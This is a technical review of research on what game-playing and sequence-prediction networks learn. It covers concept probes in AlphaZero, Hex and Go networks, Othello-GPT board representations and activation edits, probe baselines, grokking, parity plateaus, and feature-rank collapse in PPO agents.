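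The Elo figures come from the preprint, which used 1,000 games for each estimate. The 2022 paper also reports a 100-game match between the last two checkpoints, but the reported wins, draws and losses add up to only 80. Strength rose by about 11 Elo points per 1,000 steps in the second interval and about 2 in the third, so it was rising more slowly by the end, as was the total-evaluation score.

Playing strength probably keeps rising after this probe score levels off. The original AlphaZero overtook Stockfish only much later, after about 300,000 steps, although its settings differed slightly from those of the probed run. A researcher who tracked progress with this probe would probably conclude too early that learning had ended.

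Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared the checkpoints by studying their games before he saw the other results. He thought the 16,000-step version had only a crude understanding of material, while the 32,000-step version had a solid one. The next two versions differed from their predecessors mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed. The order he described matches the value-head analysis, in which material matters early and king safety becomes important later.

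Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, the researchers started matches from ten tactical openings and ten quiet ones. In the first comparison, the later checkpoint gained 365 Elo from the tactical openings and 343 from the quiet ones. In the second, the gains were 152 and 123. The 22-point difference in the first comparison is close to its standard error, which is about 18 even if all the games were independent. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial. They suggest that a policy head that spreads its probability evenly keeps the search shallow, which would delay positional skills. The better positional results would then partly reflect deeper search.

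Move preferences changed quickly too. The policy head gave all opening moves about equal probability for the first 25,000 steps. It then adopted the king's pawn opening, 1. e4, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. By 60,000 steps, it was putting 80% of its probability on four standard replies to that move. The policy loss on these positions probably fell at the same time, but the move probabilities alone are not enough to confirm this because the search targets were also changing.

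Runs that learn similar concepts can still prefer different moves. The probe results were very similar in a second training run. In a common position from the Ruy Lopez opening, however, two of four runs gave a knight move probabilities of 93% and 89%, while the other two gave it 6% and 8% and preferred a pawn move. Experts consider both moves equally good. If the knight move were the only target, the cross-entropy would be 0.07 for the run that favored it most and 2.90 for the run that favored it least. A network can therefore have a high loss on another run's choices without lacking knowledge or strength.

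### Hex concepts in play and in the network

Hex allows a closer comparison because Lovering and colleagues tested both whether a probe could read each concept and whether the program could use it. They studied 21 checkpoints of the strongest 9×9 agent from Jones's experiments, an eight-layer network with a 64-node search.

Seven of the nine concepts are patterns that help one player connect or block. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other and the pieces connect. The remaining two are cells that nobody should fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

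The researchers generated 2,500 boards per concept for the probes. They placed the pattern in different parts of the board and added random enemy pieces. The boards without the concept had the same kinds of pieces, but with the pattern's pieces scattered at random.

The behavioral tests used 100 boards per concept. In the bridge test, both players have nearly finished a winning chain, and the opponent plays into one of the bridge's two cells. AlphaZero wins if it fills the other cell and loses if it plays elsewhere. The game has to depend on this move because AlphaZero might otherwise ignore the bridge and still win later.

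Performance on these tests began to improve about halfway through training. The program improved with its search before the policy head improved alone. Probe accuracy began to rise only after behavior had started to improve, though both leveled off near the end of training. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts and that the network learns them as it is trained to match the search.

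They also tested whether the network spends early training learning which cells touch. The first layer has a list of numbers for each cell, and they checked whether neighboring cells had similar lists. This similarity also began to appear about halfway through training, after the first improvements in behavior, so the network did not learn the layout of the board first and the patterns afterward.

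### What the order in Hex implies

Search can make a program play better than its network would alone. A rating that includes search would reflect bridges that the search finds, even before the policy head reliably chooses them. Ratings without search are a better guide to what the weights have learned, although Lovering and colleagues did not rate the policy head alone in full games.

When search discovers a better move, a program may get stronger before its training loss falls. As an idealized example, suppose a position has ten legal moves and the policy head gives each of them 10%. The cross-entropy is then ln 10, or 2.30, whatever the target is. If the search improves and its visits go from an even split to 90% on the winning move, the program plays much better. The policy loss stays the same because the target's entropy falls by 1.76 nats and the policy's divergence from the target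 rises by the same amount. The loss falls only when the policy head learns the move. It would be 0.77 if the policy head gave the winning move 60% and spread the rest evenly.

The behavioral tests are easy to pass with search. In the bridge test, the right reply completes a winning chain, so the search has to try that move only once to reach a won game. It may pass without anything that should be called a concept. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests of helpful patterns could be seen as testing one skill, stopping an opponent who is about to win.

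The order also depends on the definition of first improvement, which was a 5% increase over the starting value. A behavioral pass rate of 10% on 100 boards has a standard error of 3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a probe accuracy of 80% on about 500 test boards. Because the behavioral measure is noisier, it is more likely to cross the threshold early by chance and appear to improve first. Averaging over three random seeds reduces this problem but does not remove it. A probe that starts at high accuracy also has less room to improve, and a linear probe may miss a concept that the network already represents in a more complicated form.

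Over the whole training run, the lag is small. In an appendix, Lovering and colleagues show that the agent's Elo, measured with search, and its probe accuracy improve at about the same time. They didn't test cause and effect, which would require altering the part of the network that represents a bridge and checking whether the program then misplayed bridges.

### Where Hex concepts appear

The layer where probes best detect a Hex concept depends on how soon the concept matters. Lovering and colleagues made two versions of their patterns. In the short-term version, the pattern connects to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. In the long-term version, it doesn't connect to them, so it can only help later. By the end of training, probes detected long-term concepts best in the middle layers and short-term ones best in the final layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same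 tendency.

They suggest that a short-term concept may need more layers because it depends on the whole board, including the chains to both edges, or that it may appear near the output because it directly decides the next move. They see a similar pattern in the chess plots, where check is clearest in higher layers and material in lower ones. Neumann and Gros compare the Hex result with their own finding that large networks learn early and late positions differently, although they measured loss on individual positions rather than concepts.

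The long-term concepts are another reason not to judge a middle layer only by the moves that the logit lens reads from it.

### Wasted moves

The trained Hex agent still makes pointless moves. In tests that required it to avoid dead or captured cells for the rest of the game, it filled one about 25% of the time. Probes also detected these concepts less well than the others.

Many of these moves do no harm, because training rewards slow and fast wins equally. Lovering and colleagues give an example position in which the value estimates of most moves are above 0.98. In 49 of 100 games continued from that position, the agent took more moves than it needed, which does not lower its Elo. A wasted move in an undecided game would do harm, because it gives the opponent a free turn, but the 25% figure does not separate the two cases.

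### Go terms in a weak and a strong network

Networks of very different strength can give similar probe results. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, compared two fully trained Go networks. One learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games and reached the level of a good amateur. The other, ELF OpenGo, learned through self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did, and is much stronger.

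The labels came from comments that volunteer reviewers wrote on about 9,500 full-size games. A probe took the network's activations for a position and predicted whether the comment on it contained a given Go term. The researchers scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random position whose comment contains the term above a random one whose comment does not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Term | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
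|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a corner approach | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | Standard local sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko | Repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Force | Requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The self-play and imitation networks' scores correlated at 0.97 across all the words, including ordinary ones. The self-play network did slightly better on most Go terms. Its larger advantage on ko may come from its input, which includes earlier positions. The imitation network also did significantly better than an untrained network of the same design.

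These scores are a poor substitute for playing strength, since a huge difference in skill produces only a small difference in AUC. This is partly because the labels come from reviewers' comments, which often omit obvious features and discuss moves that nobody played. When Tomlin and colleagues instead used simple rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board, the average AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.96 for the imitation network and from 0.70 to 0.98 for the self-play network. Probes worked best in early layers for these visible patterns and in later layers for the commentary terms. Because the study examined only finished networks, it cannot show when either kind of concept appeared during training.

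### Newer studies with loss or checkpoints

Recent work comes closer to comparing loss with probe results. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) recounts that Othello models that see only lists of moves still represent the board in a form that linear probes can read. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary model of this kind with a "myopic" one, in which errors on later moves cannot influence what the model computes at earlier ones. The myopic model's training was less stable and ended with worse performance, and probes recovered the board from it much less accurately. But the comparison covers only two models, and neither loss nor move-prediction accuracy measures how well they would play against an opponent.

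Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, followed small language models over eight checkpoints as the models learned tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. They report move accuracy rather than loss. After training, the models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setting, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the original models when forced to use the same answer format.

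The researchers then measured how well different kinds of position separated along the main axis of a two-dimensional map of the activations. In the middle of their best model, separation by stage of the game became 8.5 times as strong during training. Separation by strategic situation, such as having to block a win, also rose but stayed weak. They conclude that training rearranged information the model already had and added no new concepts. Such a map is crude, so the weak separation alone does not prove that the model lacked strategic knowledge. The result still shows that play can improve a great deal without a matching change in the concepts researchers look for.

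Behavior alone can also show the order in which a network learns skills. The chess transformer in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) first learned to find one legal move on familiar kinds of board, then on unfamiliar ones. It later learned to give high probability to all the legal moves, again on familiar boards first.

All these methods depend on concepts that people have already defined. McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the features they found in AlphaZero's later layers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a search of the network for knowledge that people do not yet have. A network that learned such knowledge could keep lowering its loss and getting stronger without raising any probe score.

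The Hex agent's checkpoints have Elo ratings and probe scores but no losses. Adding the losses would show whether the loss falls when the search first uses a concept or only when the network begins to represent it.

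## How much does a probe's accuracy prove?

A probe's accuracy proves that a formula of a certain kind can read a concept from a network's activations. It doesn't prove that the network worked the concept out, because most of it may already be readable from the input. It also doesn't prove that the network uses the concept to choose moves. Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal Othello moves, is the best-studied case, because researchers can calculate the true board from the list of moves and edit the network's internal representation of the board.

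### A network that predicts legal moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs flip to the player's color. The network receives only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or F4, with no board, colors or rules.

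One version of the model learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the first version's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain these low error rates, because a version trained without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

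The training loss of the random-game version does not indicate playing strength. Every legal move is about equally likely to come next, so the loss is lowest when the network gives all of them the same probability. A network that reached this minimum and sampled its moves would play like a random player.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. They used linear probes and nonlinear ones, which have an extra layer and can combine activations in more complicated ways. They also trained probes on a network with the same design but random weights. Its activations still contain some information about the moves, so this comparison shows how well a probe can do on an untrained network. The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

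| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time, and probes on the random network make over 40% fewer errors than that. The random network also helps address a common objection to nonlinear probes, that they may be powerful enough to work out the board by themselves. A probe that could learn the flipping rules from traces of the moves should do so on the random network too, but the nonlinear probe hardly improves on the linear one there. The control isn't conclusive, because random weights may scramble the moves and make the rules harder to learn.

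### Editing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed it and watched the predictions. The procedure had four steps:

1. They took an unfinished game and chose one square to change, for example from white to black.
2. At a middle layer, they adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe reported the altered board.
3. They ran the next layer, adjusted its activations in the same way, and continued to the last layer.
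4. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

The repetition in step 3 is necessary because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, the layer right after the first edit changed the disc back.

If the altered board has N legal moves, the score counts the illegal moves among the network's top N predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Scored against the altered board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the top N counts as two errors because it displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means about one wrong move in 17 positions. On boards that no legal game can produce, editing reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards could not have appeared in training, so this is good evidence that the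 network calculates legal moves from its representation of the board.

### The wrong question

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) attributed the linear probes' poor results to how the discs were labeled, although the results had suggested that the network stores the board in a complicated form. The study used the same random-game network but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly. With black and white labels, linear probes reached 75.0% and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

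If a network stores ownership and whose turn it is as separate quantities, a linear probe for black and white will fail even when the network represents every disc correctly. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The product m × t is then +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t matches the product in all four cases, but a nonlinear probe can compute the product.

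Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake of probing for black and white pieces as "projecting our preconceptions", since colors seem natural to people but the rules of Othello are the same for both players. The same caution applies to other low scores. Probes trained on AlphaZero never detected the number of pawns on the same color squares as the player's bishop, but the network could hold that information in a form the researchers did not test for.

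Relabeling also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer to push a square toward "mine", "yours" or "empty". Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, similar to the gradient method's result. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found that the activations encode which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that signal for one disc reduced the average from 1.69 to 0.49, so the signal also affects the predictions, though this edit left more errors than the other two.

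### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even a good probe score may come mostly from easy information. In Othello, the move list directly reveals which squares are occupied and who first placed a disc on each. Only the flips require real calculation. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from a simple description of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's share of it is

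share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple description, and a negative share means it does worse. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg's strictest floor uses the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped, along with how long ago each disc was placed. It classifies about 80.4% of squares correctly with black, white and empty labels. (Garg rounds this to 0.80, but 0.804 reproduces the published shares.)

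For those labels, the nonlinear probe scores 0.892 and the linear probe 0.745:

- Nonlinear: (0.892 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.088 / 0.196 = 0.45
- Linear: (0.745 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = −0.059 / 0.196 = −0.30

With "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels, the floor is about 0.81 and both probes score about 0.985. They achieve (0.985 − 0.81) / 0.19, or 0.92, of the possible improvement over the floor. By the same measure, an accuracy of 89% is less than half of the possible improvement.

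The result depends on what the floor includes. Garg tried three descriptions, each adding to the one before.

| Information in the floor | Floor, black/white | Nonlinear share, black/white | Linear share, black/white | Linear share, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 72% | 33% | 96% |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 68% | 24% | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 45% | −30% | 92% |

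A floor that roughly estimated the flips would be even higher, which would reduce every share. Empty squares also inflate the overall accuracies because they are so easy to predict. On occupied squares alone, the strictest floor's accuracy is only 64%.

The 45% figure is less reliable than the others. Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study, and describes the scores as lower bounds. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would recover about 91% of the same headroom. The two results aren't strictly comparable because Garg kept whole games apart for testing, whereas Li and colleagues split individual examples at random, so positions from one game could appear in both the training and test sets. Still, a better-trained probe would probably recover well over 45%. More training is less likely to lift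 the linear black/white probe above the floor, since even the best one in the original study, at 79.6%, falls just below it.

Another test supports this conclusion. Garg trained linear probes on the simple description alone, then on the description and the activations together. For the "black" and "white" labels, adding the activations barely changed the accuracy, from 76.8% to 76.7%. For the "mine" and "yours" labels, it raised the accuracy from 80.8% to 98.9%.

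A floor can reveal problems that a random-network baseline misses. The original linear probe beat the random network by about six percentage points, but the floor accounts for all of that, so the gain is not evidence that the network represents colors. Random networks can also be very weak baselines. In Nanda and colleagues' study, probes on one got only 34% to 37% of squares right, while choosing the most common state for each square at each point in the game got 61.8%. Selectivity, the control used in Hex, compares real boards with shuffled ones, so it tests something different.

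Floors and ceilings can also move when the data change. In an artificial statistics task, Garg found that a probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, while its share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%. The network still had the information, but the new data contained less of it, and the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47. If researchers tested each self-play checkpoint on its own games, they could mistake a change in the games for a change in the network.

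### Do different models learn the same board?

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes can pick up accidental correlations and don't show how a network arranges its information as a whole. Instead, they trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and compared them with one another. After training on all the random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time.

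Yuan and Søgaard then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's final-layer activations into another's. After alignment, the average cosine similarity, which is 100% when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, ranged from about 69% to 97% across the pairs, datasets and methods in their main comparison. Adjacent squares on the board also tended to have similar internal codes. They call this considerably stronger evidence for a learned board than the earlier probes.

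The similarity scores don't support such a strong claim. The compared models had trained on only 20,000 games, and the versions trained on random games still made illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time, so models can be very similar before they have learned the rules. The scores also don't show what information the models have in common. Because both models receive the same moves, part of the similarity may come from simple facts such as the move number, so the scores need a baseline, just as a probe's accuracy does.

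Their other test, which required the models to produce two moves in a row, is more informative. After full training on random games, the error rate on this test was between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the two moves were independent and each had the one-move error rate of below 0.1%, the models would fail less than 0.2% of the time. Either the models have trouble updating the board after their own move, or the two-move task differs from the one-move task in some other way. For championship games, two-move error rates ranged from about 22% to 37%.

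### A board or a collection of rules?

Researchers who say Othello-GPT has a world model mean that it keeps track of the board and uses that information to find legal moves. The alternative is that it has learned many narrow rules that usually give the right answer.

The best evidence for rules comes from individual neurons. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For example, a neuron might be active when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own, which makes C0 a legal move along that diagonal. Trees at most four questions deep explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 (counting from 0).

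To check that these neurons do what the trees describe, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns for each square that each make a move there legal. When they switched off the neurons that matched one pattern, the move's probability fell by an average of 0.057 if that pattern made the move legal and by 0.031 if the other one did. It fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 5.8% of cases in the first group and 1.5% in the second. The neurons clearly help the network apply the rules, but other parts of the network often make up for their loss.

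Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts. In the second half of a game, the correct legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are likely to be legal moves late in the game, so the network may be able to predict legal moves without tracking every disc. The result also held when the researchers looked only for the discs that make each move legal. But editing the network's internal board in late positions still changed its predicted moves, and errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

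The two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. The rule for C0 takes three squares of the board as input, so rules of this kind need a representation of the board. Singh and colleagues place most of the computation of the board state in layers 0 to 4 and the legal-move rules in layers 5 and 6.

Researchers disagree mainly about how the network builds its representation of the board. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work on a neuron that, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This rule ignores the colors of the discs on B4 and C4, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other neurons have to correct it. A board representation built this way could be accurate on most positions without coming from a general understanding of flips. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language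 Models*, argue that language models in general combine simple shortcuts with more sophisticated mechanisms, and that researchers should ask which of them carries out a given task. Whether a network uses a world model or a set of rules is therefore partly a question of degree. Researchers can test whether the network treats the same board in the same way regardless of the moves that led to it.

### Testing for a consistent board

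High legal-move accuracy is weak evidence that a model represents the board consistently. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a variant of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh uses no information about the board, but it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

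Vafa and colleagues propose two stricter tests, both of which use continuations several moves long. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above some small threshold.

- *Compression.* Two different lists of moves lead to the same position, so the same continuations are legal after both. A pair passes if the model accepts exactly the same continuations after each list, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
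- *Distinction.* Two lists lead to different positions. Some continuations are legal after the first but not after the second, and the test uses the shortest of these. Recall is the share of them that the model accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the differences that the model makes between the two lists that are real.

The one-seventh program treats every list alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has zero recall on the distinction test. A model needs to do well on both tests.

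The researchers applied the tests to transformers trained on the turns of New York taxi rides. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were valid, and the models' activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. But the models did badly on the new tests, and the street map implied by their predictions contained impossible streets. Their routes also failed when the researchers forced detours.

In Othello, the result depended on the training games. A model trained on championship games failed the tests and performed poorly after moves it would not have made, while one trained on random games recovered the true structure. Random games include every kind of legal move, even terrible ones, so they reach many positions that experts avoid. Li and colleagues' probe had correctly read more than 90% of squares from a championship-trained network, so a fairly high probe score is compatible with an inconsistent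 model of the game.

The championship result calls for some caution, for two reasons. A model of human play should give bad moves a low probability, and the test may count this as rejecting a legal move. Two routes to the same position can also suggest players of different skill, and then the best prediction of the next move differs. Neither problem arises with random games.

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it learns something new. They assigned each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and recorded its answers for other move lists. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the model generalizes from the board, it should always give the same answer for two lists that lead to the same board. For lists that lead to different boards, its answers should differ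 about half the time, since the labels are random.

The Othello models tended to generalize from the set of legal next moves rather than from the true state of the board. They gave similar answers for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both. Vafa and colleagues also found that models that tended more strongly to generalize from the true state did better when trained on new tasks that depend on that state.

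This does not contradict the successful edits or the 2024 result for random games. Two boards with the same legal moves now may have different legal moves later, so a network has to distinguish them to predict a whole game. It can do so and still rely on the legal moves when it learns a new task, because its original training rewarded legal moves. The follow-up also changes the model's weights, so it measures how a network learns from its representations, not how it used them before.

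### Present, used and decisive

Information is *present* if a probe can read it from the activations more accurately than from a suitable baseline. For a trained network, the probe should also be more accurate than the same probe on a network with random weights. These comparisons don't show what the network does with the information, as Garg acknowledges.

A network *uses* information about a concept if changing that information changes the output in the way the concept implies. Beckmann and Queloz draw a similar standard from recent philosophical work: a representation must have a causal role and help explain why the network succeeds. The output must change in the expected way because almost any large disturbance will alter some predictions. The Othello edits are convincing because the new predictions matched the legal moves on a specific altered board. Singh and colleagues' second pattern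 provides a similar check by showing how much damage the missing neurons do where they should matter less.

Information is *decisive* if it determines the output even when other information conflicts with it, or if the network fails without it. Editing the network's internal board makes it conflict with the move list, which still implies the original position. The output matched the edited board almost every time, but only when the researchers repeated the edit through the later layers. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, information about the winning line is present and raises the winning move's probability, but the network still ranks another move higher.

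Switching off neurons can seem to have little effect if the measure is too coarse. When Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for a pattern, the network's legal-move accuracy in the affected positions stayed at 99.4%. Accuracy can miss a large effect here because illegal moves start with almost no probability, so a legal move can lose most of its probability and still rank above them. Switching off the neurons cut the legal move's probability by at least nine tenths in 29% of positions, compared with 9% for the control pattern.

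## What can both loss and playing strength miss?

A network can learn something important while its loss and task performance both stay flat. It can also deteriorate internally while still playing well, or have a superhuman rating despite a weakness that a beginner could learn to avoid. The clearest evidence of hidden learning comes from mathematical tasks, not games. Evidence of hidden decline comes partly from Atari games, and evidence of hidden weakness comes from Go.

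### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training examples and getting new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied it in a small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. The sum wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest, so test accuracy takes the place of playing strength here.

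The network soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%. To find out what had happened, the researchers first worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and combines the angles. Its score for each possible answer c is roughly a weighted sum of

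cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over five values of k, called the key frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer can come close to 1 at one frequency but not at all five, so the right answer gets the highest total. Removing any key frequency from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%.

The researchers then returned to the earlier checkpoints with two new measures:

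- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies (and a constant) contribute to the scores. It falls as the network learns to add angles.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs without the key frequencies. Memorization uses many frequencies, so removing five hardly affects it, but a network that adds angles cannot do without them.

| Epochs | Ordinary losses | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Sum of squared weights |
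|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Training and test loss both flat | Starts to fall | Rises | Falls |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops sharply |

The network therefore learned the general method well before its test results improved. The results improved suddenly when it discarded the memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute both changes to weight decay, a steady pressure toward small weights, because adding angles takes smaller weights than memorizing pairs. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

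The researchers could not have chosen the restricted and excluded losses in advance, because both depend on frequencies they found in the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, researchers usually derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will happen.

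Researchers can easily record the sum of squared weights without knowing the mechanism, and it was already falling while both losses were flat. However, it does not show what the network is learning. AlphaZero's training loss includes a penalty on the same quantity, so its total loss could fall during a plateau in which its predictions do not improve. Plotting the terms separately would reveal this.

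### Hidden progress on parities

In a parity task, the input is a row of n signs, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k positions matter. With 50 signs and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 possibilities. Even a guess with two of the three positions right gives the correct answer only half the time, which is no better than chance.

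Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained many kinds of network on this task, mostly with new examples at every step so that the networks had nothing to memorize. In most cases, the loss and the error rate stayed near chance for a long time and then fell quickly. A strict scoring rule cannot explain this sudden improvement, because the loss was also flat before it.

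Two results suggest that the networks did not find the right positions by searching at random. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but no network did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on a network's starting weights and much less on the examples it received.

A simplified network that Barak and colleagues analyzed shows how steady progress can stay invisible. It splits the positions into k groups, computes a weighted sum of the signs in each group, and multiplies the sums. Each group contains one relevant position. If all weights start at 1, the relevant weights w grow together at the rate

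dw/dt = w^(k−1)

and the others, on average, do not change. For k = 3 the solution is w = 1/(1 − t). Suppose each group has 101 positions. The 100 irrelevant signs typically add up to about 10 in either direction, so the relevant sign has little influence until w approaches 10. Once w passes 100, the irrelevant signs can never outweigh it, and the errors stop. Halfway to that point, w is only about 2. It reaches 10 after 91% of the time. For three or more relevant positions, Barak and colleagues prove that as the groups get larger, such a network spends almost all its training time with an error rate above 49%.

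The largest change in any weight since the start of training revealed this progress in ordinary networks. It grew during the plateau, and it looked different in a network trained on random labels. Unlike the measures for modular addition, this one came from theory, so a researcher could have chosen it before training. It also requires no knowledge of which input positions matter. But the theory is specific to parities, and large weight changes in a chess network would not by themselves show that it was about to improve.

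The plateau depends on the network as well as the task. In two of the designs Barak and colleagues tested, the error fell steadily from the start. According to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025), researchers have also found grokking in networks other than transformers, although some had suspected that it occurred only in transformers.

Addition and parity each have a single rule to discover, whereas a chess network learns many skills, whose separate plateaus could average out into smooth curves. Self-play is more like the parity task than the addition task because it keeps supplying new positions. The closest comparisons in games are the checkpoint studies of AlphaZero and Hex, in which concepts became readable while play was improving, not on a plateau.

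### Internal decline before a collapse

An agent's internal representations can also lose much of their variety while its score is still good. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, found this in agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method. They used six Atari games and four simulated robot tasks. In the Atari games, the score serves as the measure of playing strength.

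PPO repeatedly has the agent play for a while, then trains it to favor the actions that turned out better than expected. To prevent drastic changes, each example stops pushing an action's probability once it has changed by a set proportion. With the 10% limit used for Atari, an example of an action that started at 50% stops raising its probability at 55%. The quantity that PPO optimizes for the policy starts near zero on every new batch of play, whether the agent is good or bad, so it is a poor measure of long-term progress.

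The researchers instead looked at the network's last hidden layer, which in the Atari agents has 512 neurons. They recorded its activations on many screens and calculated the *feature rank*, the number of independent directions needed to account for 99% of the variation. Formally, it is the smallest k for which

(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_D²) > 0.99

where D is the number of neurons and the singular values σ, in descending order, measure how much the activations vary in each direction. If a layer had four neurons and singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, the squares would be 100, 25, 1 and 0.25. The first two make up 99.01% of the total, so the rank is 2. A very low rank means that the layer hardly distinguishes one screen from another.

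The rank of the policy network declined in five of the six Atari games, and the score collapsed in three. The decline in rank was gradual, but its final collapse coincided with the collapse in score. By then almost every neuron in the layer had stopped responding, and the agent chose actions almost at random on every screen. Average entropy was high, which would have been misleading because it can look like healthy exploration. In the game Phoenix, the separate network that estimates future rewards still had a high rank when the policy failed.

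Moalla and colleagues explain why PPO's limit did not prevent this. If only one neuron still responds, every screen produces the same feature at a different strength, so an update for one screen also changes the policy on all the others. PPO stops pushing an action's probability on one screen once the change reaches the limit, but updates from other screens can still move it past that limit.

The researchers also tested whether the agents could still learn by training each checkpoint for a fixed time to imitate a random network. The error left after this test grew over the course of the agents' training and rose sharply around the collapse, which fits their failure to recover. When the researchers added a penalty on changes in the inputs to the last hidden layer's neurons, the rank rose and the collapses in Phoenix and NameThisGame disappeared. This supports a causal link, although the penalty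 may also have helped by slowing the policy's changes.

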